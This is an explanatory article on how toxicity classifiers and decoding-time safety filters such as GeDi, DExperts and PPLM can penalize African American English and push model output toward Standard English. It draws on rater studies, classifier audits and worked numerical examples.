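# Do safety filters applied during text generation push language models toward standard, prestigious English?

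## Dialect, prestige and the filtering of generated text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, learn to write from huge collections of text that include insults, slurs and threats. Developers therefore often add a safety filter. In one common design, a second program called a toxicity classifier scores the model's text by how likely people are to judge it abusive or offensive. The filter then uses that score to change the text, pick a different version or block it.

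The score can also penalize harmless text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making a model less toxic. They reported that the model became worse at African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans use, and at text containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They worried that AAE speakers would have to switch to a more standard English for such systems to work well for them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed research on the best-known toxicity classifier and listed AAE, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs among the things it flags too often. Most of the evidence concerns AAE and queer speech, so it is weak support for claims about other varieties, such as Scots or Indian English.

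### Dialect, style and prestige

A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region, class or community, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Standard English is one dialect among many. In *Standard English*, the sociolinguist Peter Trudgill estimates that about 12 to 15 percent of the British population speak it natively, mostly people near the top of the social scale. He argues that it became the standard because the group with the most power, wealth and prestige used it. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety taught in US schools and favored in formal writing.

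Prestige, in linguistics, is the regard in which a community holds a way of speaking. It reflects people's attitudes rather than the quality of the grammar. According to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a University of Oregon guide to AAE, *ain't* lost its standing because people in power came to disfavor it, not because of the language system itself. Others judge speakers of a stigmatized variety less favorably for using it, but those speakers can hold it in high regard as a mark of belonging.

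Dialect is distinct from formality, and Trudgill illustrates the difference with two sentences. "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" is Standard English in a very informal style, because its grammar is standard despite the swearing. "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is in a northern English dialect, as *were* shows, but its style is rather formal. Trudgill uses *register* only for the language of a topic or activity, such as medicine or law, and a register can also be used with any dialect. For example, "There was two eskers what we saw in them U-shaped valleys" combines non-standard grammar with the technical terms of physical geography.

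In wider use, *register* often also means formality, and a prestige register is the formal, standard writing that institutions treat as correct. Standard grammar and formal style appear together so often in schools and offices that people easily mistake them for the same thing.

### Some rules of African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), an audit of six language models, puts the number of people who speak African American English (AAE) at over 30 million. Not all Black Americans speak it. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, describes it as a native variety for some African Americans and a second variety for others.

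In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognize African American English (AAE) and take it into account in teaching Standard English. The decision set off a public argument. The Linguistic Society of America responded in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that AAE is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties", and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English.

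The uninflected *be* in AAE follows a rule. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, whether or not she is singing now. This habitual *be* needs something that can recur. "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" is grammatical in AAE because it describes one church after another, but "That baptismal pool be behind the choir stands" is not, according to APiCS Online, because a single pool stays where it was built.

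Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* describes a test of the same rule that Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student, ran in 1998. She showed children of about five and six a picture of Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster sick in bed with no cookies. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Cookie Monster and the children who spoke only SAE pointed to Elmo. When she asked "Who is eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Elmo. So a program that replaces *be* with *is* changes the meaning of the sentence.

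Negative concord marks a single negation in several places, and the negatives don't cancel out. "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". AAE shares this feature with most non-standard dialects of English, and Trudgill lists the lack of multiple negation among Standard English's idiosyncrasies. AAE can also mark one negation across clauses, as in ORAAL's example "I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come up".

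*Finna* marks the immediate future. The eWAVE atlas of English varieties, in its entry *New quasi-modals*, translates "I'm finna go" as "I'm about to go". The linguistics blog Language Log derives *finna* from "fixing to", or perhaps "fitting to", and compares it with *gonna*. *Gonna* suits a vague hope of traveling the world some day, but *finna* suits something about to happen, such as going to lunch.

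A community's speech also includes in-group language, words and styles whose meaning depends on the speaker and audience belonging to the same community. The clearest example is a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use among themselves to express solidarity or pride.

### How a model writes, and what perplexity measures

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Many systems restrict which tokens can be drawn. Xu and colleagues, for example, drew only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step. With such a cutoff, even a small reduction in a dialect word's probability can exclude it entirely.

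Perplexity measures how well the model's probabilities fit a text that already exists. Multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the N tokens of the text, take the Nth root, and turn the result upside down:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model gives the words of "She is singing" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 (the figures are invented, and each word is treated as one token). Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If *be* replaces *is*, with a probability of 1/256, and the other two probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 1/4,096 and the one improbable word quadruples the perplexity of the whole sentence to 16.

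Researchers can also compute the perplexity of a continuation after a particular opening. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* does this for all four pairings of AAE and SAE openings and continuations. A model with no preference between the dialects should give lower perplexity to the continuation that matches the dialect of the opening.

One method that Xu and colleagues tested had the model write ten texts and then kept the least toxic. This filter did not change the model's perplexity, because it acted only after the model had finished writing. Perplexity therefore cannot show how such a filter affects dialect, so measuring that effect requires examining the output.

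### What a toxicity classifier returns

A toxicity classifier typically scores a piece of text between 0 and 1. The standard one in research has been Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The API also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, among others. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the service's last day, but the datasets and classifiers that researchers built with its scores will outlast it.

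Sources disagree about what a Perspective score means. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot" scoring 0.8 and interprets this to mean that 8 in 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation. They point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and that the resulting scores correspond neither to how severe a comment is nor to how much human raters agree about it.

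How much this matters depends on the filter. If the filter keeps the least toxic of ten texts, only the order of the scores has to be right. If it blocks every text above a cutoff, say 0.7, each score has to fall on the correct side of that cutoff. Scores have to be most accurate when the filter weighs them against the model's own probabilities, because the exact size of the score then affects every word.

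Perspective also scores text without information about who is speaking to whom, so a slur gets the same score whether it comes from a friend or a stranger who means harm. Classifiers learn from labels written by human annotators, who have tended to mark harmless AAE as toxic. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models that label text safe or unsafe under a written policy, so whoever writes the policy defines harm.

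### Where a filter can act

Developers can filter for toxicity at four points:

1. In the training data, by removing documents before the model learns from them. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with Perspective scores, according to Hartmann and colleagues.
2. In preference training, which adjusts a model toward the answers that people rate more highly. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of safety methods, describes one dataset for this purpose with 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, which annotators marked for helpfulness and harmlessness.
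3. During decoding, the token-by-token writing process, by changing the probabilities so that toxic continuations become less likely.
4. In the finished output, by blocking a text or choosing another before the user sees it.

Researchers classify safety methods in different ways. *RSafe* (2025) lists three stages and groups everything after training under inference. *CARE* (2025) separates methods that alter token scores during decoding from filters that run only once the response is complete.

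The question about standard English concerns *decoding-time filters*, which here means any methods that use a toxicity score to change, choose or block output while the model is writing or before anyone sees the result. Because such a filter is added to a trained model, researchers can switch it off and compare the output. Filter designs are still developing. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves a limit on how often its filter intervenes unnecessarily, although what counts as unnecessary depends on what the system treats as unsafe.

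### What "standardizing" can mean

People who complain that a filter standardizes English may mean any of three changes to a sentence like "She be working all damn day." Changing AAE grammar to SAE grammar gives "She usually works all damn day", which is just as casual and keeps the swearing. Changing casual style to formal style might give "She be working throughout the entire day", which keeps the habitual *be*. Removing the taboo word gives "She be working all day", which is still casual AAE.

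Some of these losses are easier to defend than others. A filter that removes *damn* is probably doing what its designers intended, and it also removes the word for SAE speakers who swear. Habitual *be* is not rude, so its loss is much harder to defend. Reclaimed slurs are difficult to judge because they are taboo for outsiders but may be friendly within the group. A study that counts only grammatical features will miss their removal.

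In practice the three changes may well occur together. Trudgill observes that Standard English is the dialect normally used in writing and tends to dominate formal situations, although nothing in the language requires this. A model that learned from such writing could pick up standard grammar along with formal vocabulary, even if the filter targeted only swearing.

### Three questions for the evidence

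Whether filters push models toward prestigious English is really three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A single reply in which *finna* turned into *going to* is little evidence that the loss is systematic. Filters can also degrade ordinary SAE text, so a useful test compares the same content in AAE and SAE to see whether the AAE version loses more.

Testing whether a safety filter pushes a model toward Standard American English (SAE) requires comparing the same model with and without the filter, because the model may favor SAE on its own. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" with no added toxicity filter, and five favored the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Comparing a model with and without the filter is still an imperfect test. If the developer used toxicity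 scores to clean the training data, this probably removed some African American English before the model was trained, and switching off the later filter will not restore it.

Whether a shift toward SAE goes against the user's wishes depends on the request. Someone who writes to a chatbot in AAE probably wants SAE for a cover letter, but not for a story they ask it to continue in the same voice. Many requests are less clear, and the dialect of the prompt is an unreliable guide to the dialect the user wants back. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier research which found that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE. A filter that always removes the dialect would deny them that choice, as would a model that always imitates it.

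## How toxicity scores come to penalize dialect

A toxicity classifier scores new texts by their resemblance to texts that raters labeled toxic, so it can give a harmless text a high score. Sap, Card and colleagues ran pairs of phrases through Perspective API in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English (AAE) and insults nobody, scored 95 percent.

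Xu and colleagues trace the penalty to two faults in the labeled data. Annotation bias arises when raters who don't know AAE read it as rude and label it toxic. Sampling bias arises from the choice of texts. Abusive texts often mention the groups they target, so words for those groups are overrepresented among the toxic examples even if every label is right. The research behind this account dates mostly from 2018 to 2022 and tested classifiers much simpler than today's, so it is better evidence of where the penalty comes from than of how large it is now.

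### How raters label AAE

Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets. The first, published in 2017 by the sociologist Thomas Davidson and others, holds 24,783 tweets that paid online raters marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, published in 2018 by Antigoni Maria Founta and others, holds about 100,000 tweets marked as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. Neither collection recorded dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it from each tweet's vocabulary, using a model that links words to the census demographics of the places where people tweeted them. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely it was that raters had marked it offensive in the 2017 collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the 2018 one (0.35).

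The raters could still have been right if the AAE tweets in these collections really were ruder. So Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 of the tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw a note giving its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet with a note giving the author's likely race. Without a note, raters said that 42.5 percent of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The dialect note cut this to 33.1 percent and the race note to 30.1 percent. Only the race note made a statistically significant difference to whether raters said the tweets offended them personally.

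The tweets were the same in every condition, so the drop must come from what the raters had read beforehand. Besides the name of the dialect, they had read in the instructions that certain words, such as the n-word ending in *-a*, are harmless in AAE. Some raters may have just followed the instructions, and Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few lines of guidance change the labels, but weaker evidence that the first group had misjudged the tweets out of ignorance.

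*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined which raters might misjudge AAE. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, including five in AAE with no vulgar words, and filled in questionnaires about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs judged the five AAE posts slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation. No belief predicted how offensive raters found these posts, and Black and white raters did not differ detectably.

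A second study in the same paper used 173 raters and 571 posts, many containing swearing or slurs. Here conservative raters did find the AAE posts somewhat more offensive. The difference was clearest for posts with the n-word ending in *-a*, which conservative raters judged markedly more racist.

Prejudice among a few raters therefore seems a poor explanation for the AAE labels. It better explains why some raters underrate the offensiveness of anti-Black posts. In the first study, raters who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale tended to find those posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). The lack of a difference between Black and white raters also counts against the idea that unfamiliarity with AAE is to blame, but doesn't refute it, because many Black Americans don't speak AAE and some who do may dislike seeing it in public posts.

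### How collectors find toxic text

Founta and others put abusive tweets at between 0.1 and 3 percent of the total, depending on the kind of abuse, so a random sample contains few examples to train on. Researchers usually search for suspicious words instead. The search for the 2017 collection began with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that a few Hatebase terms common in AAE were also far more common on Twitter than the rest of the list, so the search brought in a disproportionate amount of AAE. Raters then marked 77 percent of the collection offensive. A classifier trained on it therefore gets its examples of AAE mainly from tweets with swear words or slurs.

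Sap and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the 2017 collection treated *bird*, *charlie* and *yankees* as evidence that a text was not hate speech. All three words are on the Hatebase list, but people mostly use them innocently, so the search had collected many harmless examples containing them.

Classifiers can penalize words for identities in the same way. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) used artificial test sentences and a list of common identity terms to examine classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Its authors worked at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. As Davidson and colleagues summarize the result, "I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score because so many of the training comments used *gay* as an insult. The raters may have labeled all of those comments correctly, but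 the collection had too few harmless comments containing the word.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 messages, half of which contain *damn* (all the figures here are invented). Raters mark every message with *damn* as toxic and every other message as harmless. They pay no attention to *finna*, the AAE word for "about to". But the search for *damn* brought in a lot of AAE, so *finna* is unevenly spread:

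| | With *finna* | Without *finna* |
|---|---|---|
| Contains *damn*, labeled toxic | 80 | 420 |
| No *damn*, labeled harmless | 20 | 480 |

*Finna* occurs in 80 of the 500 toxic messages (16 percent) and 20 of the 500 harmless ones (4 percent). A simple classifier that weighs each word separately treats *finna* as four times as likely to appear in a toxic message as in a harmless one. The two sets are the same size, so the odds that a message is toxic start at 1 to 1, and *finna* raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the other words in "I'm finna go to lunch" are equally common in both sets, the sentence scores 0.8, and a filter that blocks everything above 0.7 would block it.

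A classifier that learns the weights of all the words together can avoid this mistake. None of the 20 messages that contain *finna* but not *damn* is toxic, so *damn* accounts for all the labels and *finna* should get no weight. With real data, the correction is often incomplete because there are many swear words, some too rare to learn from, and because common training methods penalize large weights, which tends to spread the weight across words that occur together.

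Now suppose there is also annotation bias, and the raters misread 10 of the 20 harmless *finna* messages as toxic. Of the 100 messages with *finna*, 90 now have a toxic label, so the simple classifier gives the lunch sentence 0.9. The better classifier also goes wrong this time. Among messages without *damn*, half of those with *finna* are labeled toxic and none of the others are, so it gives the sentence 0.5, but 0 if *going to* replaces *finna*. A more powerful model trained on these labels would make the same error, because *finna* does predict the raters' labels.

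### From labels to scores

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the two collections and tested it on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that raters had not marked offensive, the classifier trained on the 2017 collection labeled 46.3 percent of AAE tweets and 9.0 percent of white-aligned tweets offensive. White-aligned tweets are those whose vocabulary the dialect model associates with white Americans. The classifier trained on the 2018 collection wrongly labeled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of white-aligned tweets abusive.

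These errors are measured against the raters' own labels, so the classifiers penalized AAE more than the raters had. The opposite error was more common for white-aligned tweets. Among tweets that raters had marked abusive, hateful or spam, the classifier trained on the 2018 collection labeled 30.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets normal, but only 4.2 percent of the AAE tweets.

Davidson and colleagues repeated the exercise with five collections and a simpler classifier that used only words and short phrases. They applied it to tweets by people whose language the same dialect model strongly associated with Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labeled 17.3 percent of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of the SAE tweets. The one trained on the 2018 collection labeled 17.8 percent of the AAE tweets and 8.0 percent of the SAE tweets abusive.

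The gap remained even with expert raters. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labeled one of the five collections, and the classifier trained on it flagged AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as SAE tweets (2.3 versus 1.2 percent). But both rates are low, and that collection also came from a keyword search, so the activists' labels may not be the cause.

Nobody had checked how many of the tweets were abusive, so part of the gap could be real. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with *bitch*, the classifier trained on the 2018 collection called 7.4 percent of the AAE tweets hate speech, against 2.7 percent of the SAE tweets. Among tweets with the n-word ending in *-a*, most gaps narrowed and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection called 57.8 percent of these AAE tweets hate speech,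 against 64.5 percent of the SAE ones. This reversal makes sense because the word is more likely to be hostile when an outsider uses it. A few words therefore seem to account for a good part of the original gap, though probably not all of it.

Perspective's scores fit this reading. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues found that the scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with AAE in the two labeled collections, which are full of swearing, but only 0.06 in 100,000 randomly chosen tweets. The last figure is lower partly because AAE is rarer in a random sample, but a classifier that rated everything written in AAE as toxic would probably have produced a higher one.

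### Grammar or word choice?

A filter built on classifiers that penalize habitual *be* directly pushes a model toward standard grammar. If the classifiers mainly penalize swear words and slurs, the filter removes those first and may reduce dialect grammar only as a side effect.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They trained two classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model, on the same two tweet collections and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words. The share that the first classifier labeled offensive fell from 96.2 to 64.1 percent, and the share that the second labeled hateful fell from 27.9 to 5.5 percent. In one tweet, "These bitches don't mean us NO good" became "These people don't mean us NO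 good". Both classifiers labeled the new version normal, although it kept the double negative.

In their replication, *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund broadly confirmed the effect of swear words but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

Grammar seemed to make little difference. The first classifier labeled 28.5 percent of all the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 27.9 percent of those with markers such as habitual *be*, 28.3 percent of those with forms such as *finna*, and 28.7 percent of those with forms such as *ain't*. A fourth group, which included double negatives, had only 138 tweets, too few to conclude much.

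The grammar result is weaker than it looks because every tweet in the comparison was AAE. A penalty on AAE grammar in general would have raised all the figures and gone unnoticed. The list of grammatical forms was also rough. It included *gonna* and *wanna*, which many SAE speakers use, and phrases such as "bitches was", which mix grammar with swearing.

Even after the swear words were replaced, the first classifier called 64.1 percent of the tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for AAE tweets in general. Some swear words remained. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the reworded tweets, only 78 percent had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. The rest of the excess could come from topic, or from harmless AAE words that had gained weight in the classifier's scoring, as *finna* did in the worked example.

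On this evidence, word choice accounts for most of the measured penalty, and the effect of grammar is unresolved. Settling that question would require pairs of sentences with the same content and no swearing, one in AAE and one in SAE. Harris and colleagues recommend a direct comparison with SAE grammar.

### Where current systems stand

Guard models have a wider knowledge of English than the classifiers of 2019, and they apply a policy that covers much more than rudeness. In principle, they could distinguish an insult from a harmless sentence that uses the same words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested this in eleven languages in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026).

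They ran five open systems on published test sentences. Some were harmless look-alikes of hate speech, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark in order to condemn it, or swearing aimed at no one. Others were hateful without containing a slur, a swear word or an open insult. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a system gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The keyword list gives no scores, so its figure is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of sentence. These are the results for English:

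| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The guard models are clearly better than the older systems at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones, and the larger Qwen3Guard beats the smaller one on both kinds of error. Individual human raters reached 0.99 on the same English sentences, but that score is high partly because the test's makers kept only sentences on which most raters agreed. PolyGuard ranks the sentences best but also flags the largest number of harmless ones, which suggests that its cutoff is strict for this material. A filter that only ranks drafts might therefore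 do fairly well with PolyGuard, but one that blocks whatever PolyGuard labels harmful would block a lot of harmless text.

Across the eleven languages, the systems did reliably worse than human raters in 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language. The larger guard models did better than the small one in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69.0 percent of the harmless sentences and missed 15.9 percent of the hateful ones.

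Sabadin and colleagues' results call for caution, partly because they used the guard models to judge hate speech, while developers build these models to judge requests to a chatbot. Two of the three authors also co-founded Tuteliq, a company that sells harm-detection systems, and the third advises it. The paper argues for judging messages by what they do, an approach that Tuteliq also works on. The authors have published their code and the output for every sentence, so others can check the figures.

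*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) examined how four filters that developers use to clean training data, and three guard models, treat mentions of identity in ordinary web pages. The guard models flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 38.1 against 21.5 percent for Llama Guard, 48.1 against 33.0 percent for MD-Judge and 68.3 against 43.6 percent for Qwen3Guard. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had already flagged, so they are far higher than the rates for ordinary text.

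Of the four data filters, only a blocklist of sexual vocabulary showed the same pattern, at 76.8 percent against 48.5 percent. The guard models' verdicts also agreed with that blocklist more than with any other filter. The sentences about the two groups were not matched for content, so some of the gap may reflect sexual material on the pages that mention transgender people, rather than the mention itself. Whatever the cause, when both stages remove more text about a group, the model trains on less text about that group, and a guard model then blocks more of what the model writes about it.

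Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those the guard models had flagged. Two people are too few to represent human judgment. Stranisci and colleagues had also chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday use.

Neither of the 2026 studies tested AAE as a variety. Sabadin and colleagues list a dialect penalty among the failures of current moderation, but the evidence they cite is the two papers from 2019. The error rates in those papers come from small classifiers trained on tweets, so they can't be taken as the error rates of a guard model released in 2025. The English results give some hope that larger models make fewer such mistakes, but the Arabic and Hindi results are a reason not to assume that this holds for AAE.

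## How a toxicity score changes the words a model writes

A filter that penalizes African American English (AAE) can make a model reply in more standard English than it otherwise would (substitution), or it can block the reply or cut it off partway (suppression). If an unfiltered model would write "I'm finna go" as a line of dialogue, substitution might produce "I'm about to go" and suppression might produce an error message. Users can easily miss a substitution because they never see the line it replaced.

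The result depends mainly on the method:

| Method | What the filter does | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Changes the probability of each possible next word | Substitution |
| Gradient steering | Changes the model's internal state before each word | Substitution |
| Ranking | Returns the least toxic of several finished drafts | Substitution |
| Guard model that blocks | Withholds a response or cuts it off | Suppression |
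| Guard model that triggers a rewrite | Makes the same model or another one write again | Substitution |

All of these methods rely on toxicity scores that tend to be higher for African American English (AAE) because of how people collected and labeled the training data. The methods differ in how large the gap in scores has to be before the dialect disappears from the model's output.

### Reweighting with a classifier

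In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a small language model to guide a larger one. They trained the small model on online comments that people had labeled toxic or nontoxic, and it can predict the next word as if the comment were either toxic or harmless. Profanity and obscenity count as toxic in this dataset, along with threats, insults and identity hate.

The method, GeDi, repeats four steps for every word:

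1. The large model computes its usual probability, P, for each candidate word.
2. The guide computes the probability of the text so far plus that candidate, once in nontoxic mode (N) and once in toxic mode (T).
3. From these, the filter computes the probability that the text is nontoxic, C = N / (N + T), if it treats the two kinds of text as equally common beforehand.
4. The filter multiplies P by C raised to the power ω, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

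new probability ∝ P × C^ω

The exponent ω sets the filter strength, and at ω = 0 the filter does nothing. Dialect gets lost at step 3, where harmless words lower C if they are more common in toxic comments than in other comments.

Suppose the model has written "I'm" and has two candidates for what comes next, *finna* with a probability of 0.60 and *about to* with 0.40. The guide gives a C of 0.70 for *finna* and 0.95 for *about to*. (The figures are invented, and each candidate counts as one token.) At ω = 1, the weights are 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the AAE form gets 0.42 / 0.80, or about 0.53. Higher values of ω cut its share quickly:

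| Filter strength ω | Weight of *finna* | Weight of *about to* | AAE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.380 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.310 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.239 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.00001 | 0.086 | 0.0002 |

The classifier rates *finna* as probably harmless here, so a filter that blocked only text rated as probably toxic would allow it, but reweighting at ω = 10 nearly eliminates it. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30 by default. At that strength, the AAE share would fall to 0.23 even if C were 0.90 for *finna* and 0.95 for *about to*.

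Results from different values of ω are therefore hard to compare. Xu and colleagues set ω to 0.3 when they measured GeDi's perplexity, because the default value made the perplexity almost infinite. At 0.3, the AAE share in the example would be 0.58, which is close to the share with no filter.

The effect also depends on how the software picks words. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable word instead of drawing one at random. Under that rule, the model in the example always writes *finna* until ω reaches about 1.3, and always writes *about to* above that.

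GeDi also removes some words. It keeps candidates in descending order of C until they hold at least 20 percent of the reweighted probability, keeps any others with a C above 0.8, and sets the probability of the rest to zero. In the example, *about to* has the highest C and holds more than 20 percent by itself, while *finna* has a C of 0.70, below the 0.8 threshold. The full method would therefore remove *finna* even at ω = 1, so the table understates the loss.

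The penalty on a word also depends on the text before it. Suppose an AAE word halves the guide's odds that a text is nontoxic. After a clean opening, the odds might fall from 20 to 1 to 10 to 1, which lowers C from 0.95 to 0.91. After an opening that the guide scores at even odds, C falls from 0.50 to 0.33. At ω = 10, the word loses 37 percent of its weight after the clean opening and 98 percent after the even-odds one. If AAE lowers the score, each AAE word may make the next one less likely to be chosen. GeDi partly offsets this by adjusting for length, so a single word moves the score less in a long text.

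Reweighting can also occasionally cause suppression. One version of GeDi sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence. Krause and colleagues' explanation was that the guide could not classify a text as nontoxic with high confidence until the text had ended, so the reweighting favored ending early. They fixed this by adding a starting assumption that the text is nontoxic.

Krause and colleagues asked people to rate the output for toxicity and linguistic quality. A fluent switch from AAE to SAE would not necessarily lower either rating, so this evaluation could not have detected it.

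### Reweighting with two language models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, compared the predictions of two separate models. They trained an "expert" on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had. For each candidate word, the method takes the main model's raw score, z, and adds the difference between the expert's score and the anti-expert's:

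new score = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

Converting raw scores to probabilities turns this addition into multiplication:

new probability ∝ P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

The number α plays the same role as ω, and Liu and colleagues set it to 2 for toxicity. If the expert gives *finna* half the probability that the anti-expert does, and both give *about to* the same probability, the weight of *finna* falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × (1/2)², or 0.15, while *about to* stays at 0.40. The AAE share is then 0.27.

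Because only the ratio counts, a dialect word isn't penalized for being rare if it is equally rare in both sets of comments. This protection depends on both sets being the same kind of text. Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the expert, in which the main model's own probability replaces P⁺. That version compares general web text with toxic comments, so it should penalize anything more common in comments than on the web, including casual spelling. In principle it would push the model toward formal style as well as away from toxicity. They found this version's output less fluent and less varied, but they did not measure formality.

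DExperts cannot restore a dialect word if the main model gives it too little probability. Before applying the formula, DExperts discards every word outside the smallest group that holds 90 percent of the main model's probability. If *finna* is not in that group, the expert's score for it makes no difference.

Liu and colleagues knew about the classifiers' racial bias, so they also had people compare the outputs. They asked the raters which text was less toxic, more fluent and more relevant to the prompt, but not whether the text kept the prompt's dialect.

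### Steering the model's internal state

GeDi and DExperts adjust the probabilities that a model produces. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, adjusted the model's record of the text so far. A language model stores numbers for every earlier token, called hidden states, and uses them to compute the probabilities for the next one. The method, PPLM, trains a small classifier to recognize toxicity from the hidden states. Before each new word it does the following:

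1. It computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would most increase the classifier's probability of "nontoxic".
2. It moves the numbers a small step in that direction, and repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. It recomputes the probabilities from the altered numbers and draws a word.

The formula for each step, where ΔH is the total change to the stored numbers and g is the gradient, is

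ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here α sets the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ controls how much the method evens out differences in that length.

The stored numbers include any information the model has about the dialect of the conversation. Dathathri and colleagues describe the steps as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". If the classifier associates AAE with toxicity, these steps could weaken the information that the opening was in AAE, and the model would then continue in something closer to SAE.

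The effect can also spread to words the classifier doesn't target. When Dathathri and colleagues steered a model toward a list of science words, related words not on the list also became more likely. In one sample, *philosophers* appeared before any listed word. Steering away from swearing might similarly reduce the casual AAE forms that often occur near it, but the science experiment doesn't show that it does.

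To keep its text fluent, PPLM penalizes large departures from the original probabilities and blends those probabilities back in at the end. The blending is usually light. Suppose steering has cut the probability of *finna* from 0.60 to 0.10. With a weight of 0.9 on the altered probabilities, within the range Dathathri and colleagues recommend, blending raises it only to 0.13. Both safeguards pull the output toward what the original model would have written, so they protect AAE only if that model was likely to write it.

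### Choosing among finished drafts

A ranking filter returns the draft with the lowest toxicity score. Xu and colleagues used one to choose among ten drafts, and Dathathri and colleagues combined ranking with steering. Ranking alone can only return text that the unfiltered model could have written.

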